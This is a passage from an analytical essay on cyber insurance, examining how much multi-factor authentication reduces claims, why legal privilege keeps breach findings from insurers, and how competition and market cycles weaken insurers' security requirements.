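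The results for targeted attacks come from only 453 challenges on 214 accounts. *New research*, a Google blog post (Thomas and Moscicki 2019), reports that no one who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing, but the paper records just two targeted attacks on accounts with such keys.

### Three questions about MFA and a year of claims

Marsh McLennan's 2023 study compared clients' answers with their claims and included three questions about MFA. Signal strength is the event rate among firms that answered no divided by the rate among firms that answered yes.

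| Where the firm requires MFA | Signal strength | Event rate with MFA, compared with firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| All remote logins to the company network | 1.25 | 20% lower |
| All administrator accounts | 0.85 | 18% higher |
| The most critical or sensitive data and systems | 0.84 | 19% higher |
| All three | 1.44 | 31% lower |

Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA has "a strong positive impact only when implemented fully". "Strong" is generous, since all ten of the top-ranked controls scored higher than MFA's 1.44. But Woods and Seymour go too far in calling MFA the least effective of 11 controls. Marsh McLennan tested many more questions and published only the ten best and the three about MFA, so some unpublished controls may have done worse.

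The account studies and the claims study also cover different logins. None of the three questions is specifically about staff webmail, so a firm could truthfully answer yes to all of them and still let employees open their mailboxes with only a password.

### From one account to a whole firm

The table shows how many of its 1,000 accounts a firm should expect to lose to attackers over five months if each account faces the risks that Meyer and colleagues estimated for a period of that length. The last column assumes that attacks on different accounts are independent.

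| Accounts with MFA | Expected number of compromised accounts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | Over 99.9% |
| 900 | 1.08 | 66% |
| 990 | 0.18 | 16% |
| All 1,000 | 0.08 | 8% |

Most compromised accounts never lead to a claim. If each has the same small chance of leading to one, expected claims are roughly proportional to the expected number of compromised accounts, and a firm with MFA on 900 of its 1,000 accounts would have 89% fewer claims than one with no MFA. The firm would be only about 1.5 times as safe if a single compromised account always led to a claim, but because most don't, random gaps in coverage are not enough to explain Marsh McLennan's 31%.

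In practice, however, gaps in MFA coverage are not random. Attackers with many stolen passwords can keep trying until they find an account without MFA. The exempt accounts may also be unusually valuable, such as those of directors or an outside IT company. Firms have practical reasons to make exceptions. In a Google experiment that Thomas and Moscicki describe, 38% of users did not have access to their phone when asked to use it.

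Many claims also begin without a stolen login. A rough formula that allows for both problems is

reduction in claims = share of claims that start with a stolen login × share of those attacks that run into MFA × 99%

| Claims that start with a stolen login | All of these attacks run into MFA | 80% do | 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% fewer claims | 79% fewer | 50% fewer |
| 70% | 69% fewer | 55% fewer | 35% fewer |
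| 40% | 40% fewer | 32% fewer | 20% fewer |
| 20% | 20% fewer | 16% fewer | 10% fewer |

A 31% reduction in claims is thus compatible with 99% protection for each account. For example, it would occur if 40% of claims started with a stolen login and the attacker faced MFA in about 80% of those cases. Other combinations also fit, so the calculation doesn't show whether attacks that don't use stolen logins matter more than logins that MFA doesn't cover. It also assumes that attackers who face MFA give up, but some will try another way in.

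### How common the gaps are

At least 90% of firms using Marsh's application tool say they have MFA, which suggests few gaps, but counts of users are lower. Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025), which draws on data from the company's own login software, puts MFA adoption at 87% in the technology sector, the highest of any sector, and at 68% in the Asia-Pacific region. Okta's customers are not the same firms as Marsh's, but one would expect this difference if many firms answer yes before every employee uses MFA.

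Resilience's *What nearly five years of claims data reveals about manufacturing cyber risk* covers claims from the insurer's manufacturing customers from March 2021 to February 2026. Misconfigured MFA was the point of failure behind about 26% of their losses, compared with 8% for having no MFA. Resilience counts MFA as misconfigured if the firm set it up badly, did not enforce it on every account or left a way to bypass it.

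The 26% may come largely from one attack. Ransomware made up 12% of these manufacturers' claims but 90% of their losses. In the most expensive attack, a gang called BlackCat got in through misconfigured MFA. One passage in the press release, Resilience (2026), reads as though this attack accounted for the whole 26%.

The figures for all of the insurer's customers in Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) are also much lower. Resilience counts misconfigured authentication among governance failures, a broader category whose share of losses ranged from zero to 15.5% over five half-year periods.

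The figures also do not show that misconfigured MFA is worse than none. If 90% of the manufacturers had MFA and all were the same size, the average loss from missing MFA among firms without it was about 2.8 times the average loss from misconfigured MFA among firms with it. Missing and misconfigured MFA together account for 34% of losses, so on these figures, even flawless MFA at every manufacturer would have left about two thirds of the losses.

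### Getting past MFA and going around it

Criminals have found ways to defeat some kinds of MFA during login. In the most common method, a phishing email leads the victim to a server that relays the real login page. The victim enters the password and the code, the real site accepts both, and the server copies the session cookie, a small file that keeps the user logged in. The attacker can then use the account without entering another code.

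The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security detected more than 100 such campaigns against Microsoft business accounts between 2023 and early 2025. Meyer and colleagues collected their data in 2022, so their 99% figure may overstate how well ordinary MFA protects accounts today.

Other attackers never need to log in as the victim. Resilience describes a design firm where somebody flooded an employee's inbox, then called, posing as the internal security team and offering to help. The employee installed a remote-access tool at the caller's request, and within hours the attackers controlled an administrator's account. At a small financial firm, the chief financial officer wired money after an online meeting with AI-generated voices of the chief executive and a lawyer. Resilience's team recovered the full amount, but a login code would not have prevented the transfer.

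A firm's own MFA may also give no protection against a failure at one of its suppliers. Supplier incidents caused 81.5% of losses among Resilience's customers in the first half of 2024, but only 2.3% in the first half of 2026. The share caused by social engineering, or tricking people, rose from 17.7% to 85.3%. This category includes both phishing for passwords, which MFA often stops, and fraudulent transfers, which it usually doesn't. Still, the shift is large enough that the same MFA could prevent a very different share of losses from one year to the next.

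### Stronger attackers or bigger firms

Woods and Seymour suggest that Marsh's clients are large enough to attract attackers who can overcome MFA. The Google study offers some support, since codes sent by text message stopped 96% of ordinary phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks. Thomas and Moscicki report that the groups behind some of the targeted attacks charged about $750 to break into one account. They estimate that only one user in a million faces this level of risk. A gang hoping for a large ransom can afford to spend much more to break into a company.

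Even so, stronger attackers at the login cannot be the whole explanation. If every attack were targeted, the login were the only way in and each attacker tried only once, stopping 76% of attacks would give a signal strength of 1/0.24, or about 4.2. But attackers do try again, and the successful ones in the Google study faced up to nine challenges.

Stronger attackers also can't explain the two results below 1 unless they target firms with MFA, because requiring a code does not make an administrator's account easier to break into. But large firms have more incidents and may also be more likely to require MFA, which can make a useful control look harmful. In the hypothetical example below, MFA halves the risk for both large and small firms.

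| | Firms with MFA | Their events | Firms without MFA | Their events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 450 | 45 (10%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Small firms | 200 | 4 (2%) | 300 | 12 (4%) |
| All firms | 650 | 49 (7.5%) | 350 | 22 (6.3%) |

The signal strength for all firms is 6.3/7.5, or about 0.83, close to the published results for administrator accounts and critical data. Marsh McLennan did not publish MFA results by firm size, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the pattern firm size explains.

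Good management can bias the figure in the opposite direction, because well-run firms may both adopt MFA and avoid claims for other reasons. The 1.44 figure could therefore overstate or understate the true effect of MFA at Marsh's clients.

### When almost everyone answers yes

Chance could also explain much of the pattern. Suppose that 450 of 500 firms require MFA and 44 of them have an event. The signal strength then depends heavily on the other 50 firms. It is 0.82 if four of them have an event, 1.23 if six do, and 1.43 if seven do. A difference of three events would cover the whole range of Marsh McLennan's results. With 5,000 firms in the same proportions, 1.43 would be clearly above 1, but 0.82 could still be due to chance.

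Near-universal adoption of MFA makes its signal strength less reliable, but not necessarily smaller. Signal strength is the ratio of two groups' event rates, whatever the groups' sizes, and hardening had the highest value in the 2023 study although 96% of firms answered yes. It therefore doesn't follow that signal strength collapses toward 1 because nearly every applicant now reports having MFA, which is the explanation Herzenstein (2026) offers in *No MFA, No Policy*, on the blog of a company that sells login software.

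Insurers' demands could shrink the ratio indirectly if they lead firms to answer yes before their MFA works properly. But for wrong answers alone to explain a signal strength of 1.44, 69% (1/1.44) of the firms answering yes would need to have no effective protection, even if working MFA prevented every claim.

### What a yes-or-no question misses

To set a price, an insurer needs to know how much MFA reduces claims, not how well it protects accounts. In the earlier illustration, a firm without MFA had an expected loss of about $2,460 a year, and dividing by the ratio of 1.44 gave $1,710 for a firm with MFA. An underwriter who applied Microsoft's 99% figure instead would expect a loss of about $20 a year.

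Underwriters can learn something from the type of MFA a firm uses. Marsh McLennan reported in 2025 that firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other kinds. Security keys, the best-known example, tie each response to the genuine site's address, so a fake site that relays the login gets nothing it can use. A 9% reduction in an expected loss of $1,710 is worth about $150 a year, which gives a firm little reason to replace its existing system. Better-run firms may also be the first to buy such keys, which could explain part of the difference.

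According to Herzenstein, Marsh McLennan calculated the 9% by comparing two signal strengths rather than measuring it directly. Herzenstein also cites the company's own survey of 200 managers at American and Canadian financial institutions, in which only 28% of the MFA that employees used was phishing-resistant. If that is typical, most firms that truthfully say they use MFA still rely on methods that a relayed login page can defeat.

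A more useful form would have applicants report how many accounts can log in without MFA, though many would first have to find out. Chuck Norton, a security adviser at Resilience, says every client knows MFA is required but few can say what percentage of their privileged accounts use it.

If an insurer knew how many of a firm's accounts used MFA, it could reward the firm for closing gaps. When the firm in the earlier example extends MFA from 900 accounts to all 1,000, its expected number of compromised accounts falls by 93%. If the insurer asks only whether the firm uses MFA, the firm answers yes both before and after, so the improvement cannot lower its premium.

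## How attackers and lawyers limit what insurers learn from claims

An insurer that finds its question about MFA too crude should be able to use its own claims to write a better one. In principle, after a customer reports a loss, investigators work out how the attacker got in and which controls failed. Claims staff record the cause as a code, such as "stolen login" or "unpatched VPN". Analysts then compare the codes with customers' answers on their forms, and underwriters use the results to change the questions, minimum requirements or prices.

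This takes time even when every step works. Suppose a new kind of attack starts in July and the insurer adds a question about it the following January. Customers answer the question only when they renew, so half won't see it until July or later, and the last won't see it until almost 18 months after the attacks began.

### Causes of loss that swing from one half-year to the next

Between early 2024 and early 2026, social engineering replaced supplier incidents as the source of most losses among Resilience's customers. An underwriter might conclude that supplier risk has faded and deception has exploded, but shares alone can't show either. Resilience also publishes enough to estimate the losses in dollars:

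losses per policy = claims per policy × share of claims with a loss × average loss

For the first half of 2024, this gives 0.496 × 0.063 × $846,000, or about $26,400. The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation.

| Half-year | Supplier incidents, share of losses | Social engineering, share of losses | All losses per policy | Social engineering losses per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
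| Early 2024 | 81.5% | 17.7% | $26,400 | $4,700 |
| Late 2024 | 15.8% | 41.3% | $25,200 | $10,400 |
| Early 2025 | 33.5% | 46.9% | $19,300 | $9,000 |
| Late 2025 | 4.2% | 75.2% | $12,200 | $9,200 |
| Early 2026 | 2.3% | 85.3% | $7,300 | $6,300 |

Social engineering's share of losses has doubled since late 2024, but the dollars lost to it per policy have fallen by about 40%. The share rose because other losses fell faster. The latest figures will grow as recent claims develop, so the fall may not be real, but there is little sign of a surge in social engineering losses.

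The supplier figures depend heavily on a few events. In 2024 ransomware stopped the systems of Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, and CDK Global, which runs software for car dealers. Many of their customers could not work normally for weeks. Resilience saw nothing comparable in early 2026, but supplier incidents still made up 31.8% of claims, and the company warns that exposure to suppliers has not fallen.

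Only about 16 claims per 1,000 policies led to a loss in early 2026, so one more large loss could change which cause accounts for most of the total. Based on the figures in the table, 1,000 policies would have had losses of $7.3 million. Adding a single supplier loss of $10 million, about the smallest that fits Resilience's description of the worst 2024 claims, would have reduced social engineering's share of losses from 85% to 36% and raised the suppliers' share to 59%.

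Some new claims involve no attacker. Lawsuits over website tracking tools helped raise wrongful data collection to 16.7% of Resilience's claims in early 2026. These claims account for under 4% of losses, but asking applicants about MFA or backups would not help an underwriter predict them.

### How one gang made a question out of date

Some insurers began requiring endpoint detection and response (EDR) software as a condition of cover after the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021. In the second half of 2025, the Akira gang drove up the frequency of ransomware claims among At-Bay's customers by 53%, and 60% of the gang's victims had a leading EDR product.

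That doesn't show that EDR is useless, because At-Bay doesn't publish the share of all its customers that had such a product. If 60% of all equally exposed customers had one, it made no difference to their chance of becoming victims. If 80% had one, those customers were about 60% less likely to become victims than the rest.

All the victims that escaped full encryption had MDR, the round-the-clock monitoring that At-Bay sells, but At-Bay doesn't report how many firms Akira encrypted despite MDR. It is plausible that the monitoring helped, because Akira often locked files within hours or even minutes of getting in, and two thirds of its attacks came at night or on weekends. (The gang may not have chosen those times, since 73% of all hours fall outside a 45-hour working week.) An alert that the IT department saw only the next morning would usually have come too late.

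Insurers would therefore do better to ask who responds to an EDR alert at three in the morning. An insurer that still asks only whether a firm has EDR would treat a firm with nobody on duty overnight the same as one with a night shift.

### Attacks that use AI agents

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described a ransomware operation that an AI agent ran entirely without a human operator. When one login failed, the agent found a working fix in 31 seconds. But Resilience, which reports the case, had no losses from AI-specific attacks in the first half of 2026 and saw no sign of a fully automated attack in its claims.

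Those claims figures stop in June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported "a marked rise" from September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). At-Bay published its figures for 2025 in April 2026. If it keeps to that timetable, its figures for this autumn will appear in spring 2027, after underwriters have renewed many policies.

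Insurers may also fail to recognise these attacks in their claims. If an intruder gets in through an unpatched VPN, claims staff will probably record the VPN as the cause, whether a person or an AI agent entered the commands. Resilience thinks AI has mainly made deception more convincing, and points to the rising share of losses from social engineering, but the dollar amounts support that idea much less.

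The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. If so, claims could become more frequent for everyone while the same controls keep working. Insurers would then have more need to raise their base rates than to rewrite their forms.

### Why investigators often write nothing down

To learn from an attack, an insurer needs to know how it happened. In the United States, a company that suspects a breach often calls a lawyer first, and the hotline number on its cyber policy may connect to a law firm. The lawyer, known as a breach coach, then hires the technical investigators and directs their work.

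One reason for this arrangement is attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court and can extend to experts who help the lawyer give it. A related rule protects documents that a firm prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Without these protections, a report on how the attacker got in could help customers who sue the firm for losing their data.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) held 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022 for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. None of the 23 lawyers always asked investigators for a written report, and about half normally told them not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

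Several lawyers said written reports had become less common because of a 2020 ruling that the bank Capital One had to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing it. One said the share of cases that produced a written report had fallen from about 75% before the ruling to 25% or less.

Lawyers also edit the reports that investigators do write. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs", and a former investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether to call a server vulnerable.

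Lawyers are more willing to allow reports when the victim had good security, which could mislead an insurer that managed to collect them. Suppose 80 of 100 breaches happen at firms with poor security and 20 at firms with good security, and lawyers allow reports on 5% of the first group and 40% of the second. The insurer would receive four reports on poorly secured firms and eight on well-secured ones. It might conclude that good security hardly helps, although four fifths of the victims lacked it.

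The interviews can't establish how common these practices are, and they ended in 2022. Pain and Romanosky still described the problem in 2026, but they relied on other work by Woods, so their account doesn't independently confirm the interview findings.

### What reaches the insurer

Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers almost never receive written findings. Instead, the lawyer usually answers their factual questions by phone. Some lawyers show slides but won't let the insurer keep or photograph them. One insurer compared the result to "a game of telephone". One underwriter's company had overhauled its ransomware model after heavy losses in 2020, and the underwriter admitted that the new model came "from my understanding and not from real data".

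Insurers have accepted this partly because they often pay for the lawsuits too. If sharing a report with the insurer made it available to the other side, the insurer could have to pay a larger settlement. Many lawyers thought courts would probably let a firm share a report with its insurer and still keep it confidential, but no court had decided the point. Insurers also feared losing customers if they pressed harder, and one admitted that most insurers don't know how to read a forensic report.

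Some lawyers also worried that the insurer would use the findings to refuse the claim or raise the premium. Insurers rely on the threat of refusal to keep customers honest on their application forms, but the same threat gives customers a reason to stay quiet after a loss. One insurer tried to avoid this by discussing losses with customers only after paying the claim. Customers and their lawyers often still said little, even though the insurer sometimes declined to renew their policies as a result.

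The fear of lawsuits seems out of proportion to their number. Only 6% of the ransomware claims and 4% of the data breach claims that At-Bay received in 2023 and 2024 led to a class action. At that rate, a lawyer who forbids a report in every ransomware case does so about 17 times for each class action. But nobody knows on the first day which case will end in court, and a single class action can be very expensive. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms also stress the danger because doing so keeps them in charge of the response.

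### Making the findings available

Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law keep the work of responding to an attack confidential, whether or not a lawyer directed it, and limit the use of later security improvements as evidence against the attacked firm. In return, the firm would have to disclose a standard set of facts about the attack. They reject broader proposals that would also cover security work done before a breach, because these would make it harder to hold careless firms to account.

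Disclosure matters more to insurers than confidentiality. Confidentiality alone might lead investigators to write more reports, but lawyers could keep those reports in their files. Firms would probably fight hard over which facts to disclose, since anything that helps an underwriter might also help somebody suing them.

Payment card industry contracts require a certified investigator to examine any breach involving card data and to share the findings with the industry's security council. Cyber insurers could add a similar requirement to their policies, and one had drafted a clause requiring customers to hand over every investigator's report. But a customer can satisfy such a clause by making sure nobody writes a report. Trout and colleagues, writing about AI insurance, recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report as a condition of settling a major claim, which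 would close this loophole.

### Why insurers keep claims data to themselves

Even with perfect reports, one insurer sees few claims. Detecting that a control halves a 2% claim rate takes about 4,600 customer-years of data, split evenly between firms with and without the control. The hypothetical insurer with 1,000 customers would need more than four and a half years to collect this, and attackers may have changed their methods by then. Twenty such insurers pooling their data could collect it in about 12 weeks.

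Insurers have a commercial reason not to share claims data. An insurer that knows which firms are safer than they look can offer them lower premiums than its rivals do, and it loses that advantage if it shares the information. The largest insurers would also give away the most data and gain the least from anyone else's. The law is a smaller obstacle than one might expect, because American insurers have an antitrust exemption that lets them pool claims data, according to Trout and colleagues.

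In 2021, more than 20 years after the first cyber policies, major insurers set up CyberAcuView, which pools its members' data and shares the resulting analysis with them. This should help most with questions that individual insurers have too few claims to answer. Pooling can't reveal causes that nobody recorded, and it is difficult if members use different codes for the same kind of attack.

Pooling claims has worked well in anaesthesia. Trout and colleagues describe how American insurers shared confidential malpractice claims against anaesthetists, which researchers used to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid premiums 15–25% lower. Anaesthetic deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues consider the project a major reason. Cyber insurers should expect less from pooling because criminals,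 unlike the causes of anaesthetic deaths, adapt to better precautions.

### What compulsory reporting adds

Governments can demand information that insurers are reluctant to ask for. US state data breach laws require little detail about how a breach happened. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies to disclose cyber incidents, and the European Union's NIS2 directive also requires reporting. A 2022 US law requires critical infrastructure firms, such as power and water companies, to report certain incidents to the federal government, and firms that comply keep their legal privilege.

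Compulsory incident reports could show insurers which methods attackers are using, including against firms without cyber insurance. Insurers can't set prices from these reports alone, because the reports don't show how many firms without an incident had the same controls. Insurers have that information in their application forms, so the two sources would be more useful together, if the government shares enough detail to match them.

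Some firms may not comply. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey of security leaders in the United States, Britain and Ireland in which 71% said they might not report a breach.

### What has stayed the same

Some basic security advice has stayed useful through all these changes. Patching and closing unneeded connections ranked highest in Woods and Seymour's review of 18 studies, and recent claims fit that ranking. Attackers got in through VPNs or remote desktop in 80% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2024 and 87% in 2025. The technical flaws behind Resilience's losses in early 2026 were ordinary patching failures, such as an overlooked internet-facing device. The British agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

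Broad questions therefore stay useful longer than narrow ones. An insurer that asks which remote-access devices a firm has exposed to the internet can keep the question when criminals switch from one manufacturer's devices to another's. During the year, it can send warnings about the manufacturer whose devices criminals are currently targeting.

Resilience cites an estimate by Mandiant, Google's security company, that attackers now start using a flaw seven days before a fix exists, on average, which limits what patching can prevent. Closing an unneeded connection protects a device from direct attack even before there is a fix, because outsiders can't reach it.

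The value of these basics changes much more than the advice does. By the same calculation as in the table, technical flaws cost Resilience's customers about $200 per policy in early 2024, $6,400 in late 2024 and $500 in early 2026. An insurer could have required prompt patching throughout, but a discount based on the losses of late 2024 would have been about three times what the losses of 2025 could justify.

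## How competition between insurers weakens security requirements

Even an insurer that has learned from its claims which controls matter has to sell to applicants who can buy elsewhere. If a rival requires less, the stricter insurer may lose the customer before its requirements have prevented any claims.

### Why the stricter insurer loses business

In the invented example, a firm with the safeguard that halves claims pays $3,500 for its policy, and a firm without it pays $5,000. Suppose the safeguard costs $3,000 a year, and one insurer requires it while another does not. A firm that lacks the safeguard would spend $6,500 on the policy and safeguard with the strict insurer, $1,500 more than it would pay the lenient one. It has a reason to choose the strict insurer only if the safeguard would save it more than $1,500 in losses that no policy covers.

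Brokers add to the pressure. In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, which draws partly on interviews with nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London, Woods and Moore describe brokers steering applicants towards the insurers with the least demanding applications. Brokers tend to earn a percentage of the premium, so they have a reason to negotiate for wider cover with fewer conditions instead of a cheaper policy with more of them. Many of the underwriters wanted cover to become scarcer so that they could "start asking tougher questions".

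A lenient insurer should have more claims than a strict one, but claims are so rare that the difference can take years to show, while the strict insurer notices lost customers much sooner. Suppose each insurer has 1,000 similar customers, and the strict one's form prevents a fifth of claims, so that it expects 16 a year instead of 20. The lenient insurer would still have no more claims than the strict one in more than one year in four.

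If all insurers adopted the same requirements at once, none would lose business to a rival over them. The payment card industry does this through a joint council that sets a security standard, and a shop that rejects the standard cannot take cards. Woods and Moore think a similar agreement among insurers would probably break competition law. The American antitrust exemption covers the pooling of claims data, but Trout and colleagues still count antitrust law as an obstacle to agreeing on minimum requirements. A common standard would not be enough by itself either. After nearly every well-known theft of card data, investigators found that the victim had not been complying with the card industry's rules.

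### From soft market to hard market and back

Heavy losses can push insurers to tighten their terms at the same time, without agreeing to do so. The industry calls a period of scarce, expensive cover with strict terms a hard market, and a period of plentiful, cheap cover with loose terms a soft market. The cyber insurance market has gone from soft to hard and back to soft since 2019.

The loss ratios in the table come from AM Best, as reported by Insurance Journal for 2025 and by West (2026) in *Soft Market Meets Rising Threats* for the other years. The premiums and policy counts up to 2024 cover insurers based in the United States and come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. The last column divides premiums by policies.

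| Year | Loss ratio | Premiums | Policies | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44.6% | $2.3 billion | 3.3 million | $680 |
| 2020 | 66.9% | $2.8 billion | 4.0 million | $690 |
| 2021 | 65.5% | $4.8 billion | 3.7 million | $1,290 |
| 2022 | 44.6% | $7.3 billion | 3.9 million | $1,860 |
| 2023 | 41.6% | $7.2 billion | 4.4 million | $1,660 |
| 2024 | 48.8% | $7.1 billion | 4.4 million | $1,620 |
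| 2025 | 53% | $7.5 billion | Not available | Not available |

(The averages are low because more than half of these policies are small additions to other business insurance. The rise in premiums in 2025 is mostly an illusion, because one insurer, Beazley, moved business to the United States from an offshore company, as Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) and Insurance Journal explain.)

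While claims were few, insurers had competed by keeping their application forms short. After the ransomware losses, American brokers reported average price rises of 15% or more throughout 2021 and 2022, with a peak of 34.3% at the end of 2021. Insurers also began to require MFA before they would offer a quote. They could do this because they had all suffered the same kind of loss at about the same time, so a firm that one insurer refused had few less demanding insurers to turn to. The number of policies fell by 6.8% in 2021, but the figures don't separate customers who failed the new requirements from those who balked at the price.

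High prices then attracted competitors. Maria Long, chief underwriting officer at Resilience, told West that "a lot of capacity rushed in", meaning money to back new policies. By spring 2023 the average price increase had shrunk to 3.6%, and a year later prices were falling. In 2024, premiums fell by 2.3% among insurers based in the United States and by 7.1% when foreign insurers are included, the first fall on record. AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report* attributes the fall more to lower prices than to any change in the risks covered. The number of claims rose by almost 40% in the same year.

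Prices have sometimes fallen most for large customers. A broker at Marsh told S&P Global, a financial information company, that British cyber insurance prices had dropped by 7% on average but by 19% for firms with revenues of £1–5 billion. Insurers therefore seem to compete hardest for the customers whose premiums best justify the cost of interviews and audits.

Insurers have also loosened their terms. Long mentions policies that pay for injuries and pollution caused by a cyberattack, and others that restore a used-up limit within the same year. There is less evidence that insurers have dropped their security requirements. S&P Global Ratings' 2026 analysis *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that insurers still enforce robust requirements, though it gives no data. That is plausible for MFA, since nearly every applicant now reports having it and an insurer would gain few customers by dropping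 the requirement. Competition probably does more to discourage new requirements than to remove existing ones. An insurer that alone required phishing-resistant MFA would lose many applicants to its rivals.

### Whether AI-assisted attacks have raised prices

Attacks by people using AI agents rose markedly from September 2026, but by early December cyber insurance prices showed no sign of a general rise. Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, reported in mid-September that American prices were still declining, although loss ratios were rising and customers found further cuts harder to get. The head of JPMorgan had been warning of a tenfold increase in cyber risk, but Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, found in early October that insurers' rates did not reflect his warnings.

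Those reports came too early to reflect most of the surge. Marsh's clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Marsh's head of cyber insurance for the United States and Canada attributed a significant number of them to AI. Two fortnights are a small sample, but other evidence also suggests a surge. Satter's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) describes an Israeli company, Sygnia, whose investigators reached their limit in late October. Victims that must wait for help may also suffer larger losses.

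A rough calculation suggests how quickly this could matter. If claims cost the same as in 2025 for nine months of the year and twice as much for the last three, with premiums unchanged, the loss ratio would be

53% × (9 + 3 × 2) / 12 = 66%

That is about the level of 2020 and 2021, when prices rose steeply. But not every incident becomes a claim, and a few bad months may not be enough to raise prices while so many insurers are competing for business. S&P Global (2025) reported that the most prominent cyberattacks of that year had neither raised prices nor led insurers to withdraw from the affected industries.

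So far, insurers seem to have tightened their terms only narrowly. Criminals have begun to steal the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI services, and then run their own AI tools at the victim's expense. *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill* (Hinton, 2026) reports that some insurers, including QBE, now set a lower coverage limit for such losses. This protects the insurer but doesn't require customers to guard their keys any better.

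### Reinsurers as a counterweight

Reinsurers could impose requirements on many insurers at once. The NAIC cites estimates that insurers passed 50–65% of global cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022, and that the five largest reinsurers take about 62% of cyber reinsurance business. S&P Global Ratings thinks that reinsurers "hold the keys to market discipline". Trout and colleagues argue that if reinsurers and supervisory bodies had pressed for minimum controls earlier, multi-factor authentication could have spread before the ransomware losses and reduced the price shock that followed.

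Reinsurance can also make an insurer less careful. Under the most common arrangement, called quota share, the insurer and the reinsurer split premiums and losses in a fixed proportion. Suppose that checking an applicant's answers costs $100 and prevents $150 of expected losses. An insurer with no reinsurance gains $50 from the check. An insurer that passes on half of its losses saves only $75, so it loses $25 by checking unless the reinsurer shares the cost. The reinsurer has good reason to demand the check, but it may not be able to tell easily whether the insurer did it properly.

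Reinsurers also compete with one another. S&P Global Ratings describes plentiful reinsurance and somewhat softer terms in 2026, so an insurer that dislikes one reinsurer's conditions can probably find another reinsurer. Reinsurers are therefore likely to be strictest after heavy losses, when insurers are already tightening their own requirements. They would be more useful for countering weak requirements in a soft market, but they have the least power to impose conditions then.

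### The case that insurers changed little

Woods and Moore doubt that discounts lead firms to buy security, because most controls cost far more than they save in premiums. They compare a discount for controls a firm already has to student discounts on cinema tickets, which hardly persuade anyone to go to university. They add that a sensible firm would already have any control worth its cost, since it bears many losses its policy does not cover.

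The last point assumes that firms know what a control is worth and act on it. Hamilton had millions of dollars at stake and still had not finished rolling out MFA. The article also predates the hard market, in which insurers relied more on refusing coverage than on offering discounts. Its argument about discounts has held up well, but its finding that policies contained few security obligations describes a soft market.

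Talesh's 2025 book *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* reaches a similar conclusion, based on 70 interviews and years of attending industry conferences. Talesh calls insurers "symbolic regulators" whose prevention services look reassuring but do little. The first reason Talesh gives is the soft market, in which insurers competing for customers were reluctant to reward good security or punish bad. Insurers offered staff training, network scans and a few hours of expert advice, but one former broker and underwriter estimated uptake at under 10%. Some customers feared that the insurer would use what it learned to refuse a claim. Others thought the services were poor, which is unsurprising given the small premiums that funded them. Customers did use the lawyers and investigators that insurers provided after a breach.

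The 10% figure is an interviewee's estimate, and Talesh collected the evidence between 2016 and 2022, so much of it describes the years before insurers began to insist on MFA. Low use of free, optional services is also weak evidence about requirements that a firm must meet to get a policy. Even so, the interviews suggest that some insurers judged these services by whether they helped to sell policies, which competition would encourage them to do.

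### The case that clients became safer

Others give insurers more credit. According to Reinsurance News, AM Best thinks better security among policyholders is helping contain losses and that insurers increasingly work with clients to manage risk. The spread of MFA is the clearest sign that insurers can change what firms do, though some firms would have adopted it anyway. Woods and Wolff also mention a technology-focused insurer that warned customers about weaknesses ransomware gangs were exploiting and saw ransomware claims fall by 65% between April and September 2020. The fall is impressive in a year when ransomware was spreading, but without a similar group of unwarned customers, nobody can say how much of it the warnings caused.

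The market's recovery looks at first like stronger evidence, since the loss ratio fell from 65.5% in 2021 to 41.6% in 2023, just after insurers tightened their requirements. But insurers had also raised their prices. An insurer earns a premium gradually over the policy year, so the premiums earned in a calendar year are roughly the average of that year's sales and the previous year's. On that basis, American insurers earned about $3.8 billion in 2021 and $7.3 billion in 2023, and their losses were

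2021: 65.5% × $3.8 billion = $2.5 billion

2023: 41.6% × $7.3 billion = $3.0 billion

Losses therefore rose by about a fifth, while the number of policies, averaged over two years in the same way, rose by about 7%. The loss ratio improved because premiums nearly doubled. Stricter requirements may still have kept losses from rising more, but the ratio can't show whether they did.

Comparing insured firms with the whole economy has a different weakness, because insurers choose their customers. Suppose that over several years losses grow by 70% among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. Insurers might take credit for the difference even if it came only from their choice of customers. For example, suppose 65% of an insurer's customers are careful firms with expected losses of $1,000 and the rest are careless firms with expected losses of $4,000, for an average of $2,050. Attacks then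 become more common, and every firm's expected loss grows by 250%. If the insurer has meanwhile replaced its careless customers with careful ones, its average rises only to $3,500, or by 71%, although no firm has become safer. Policy limits and exclusions would hold down insured losses further.

### What the gaps between insurers show

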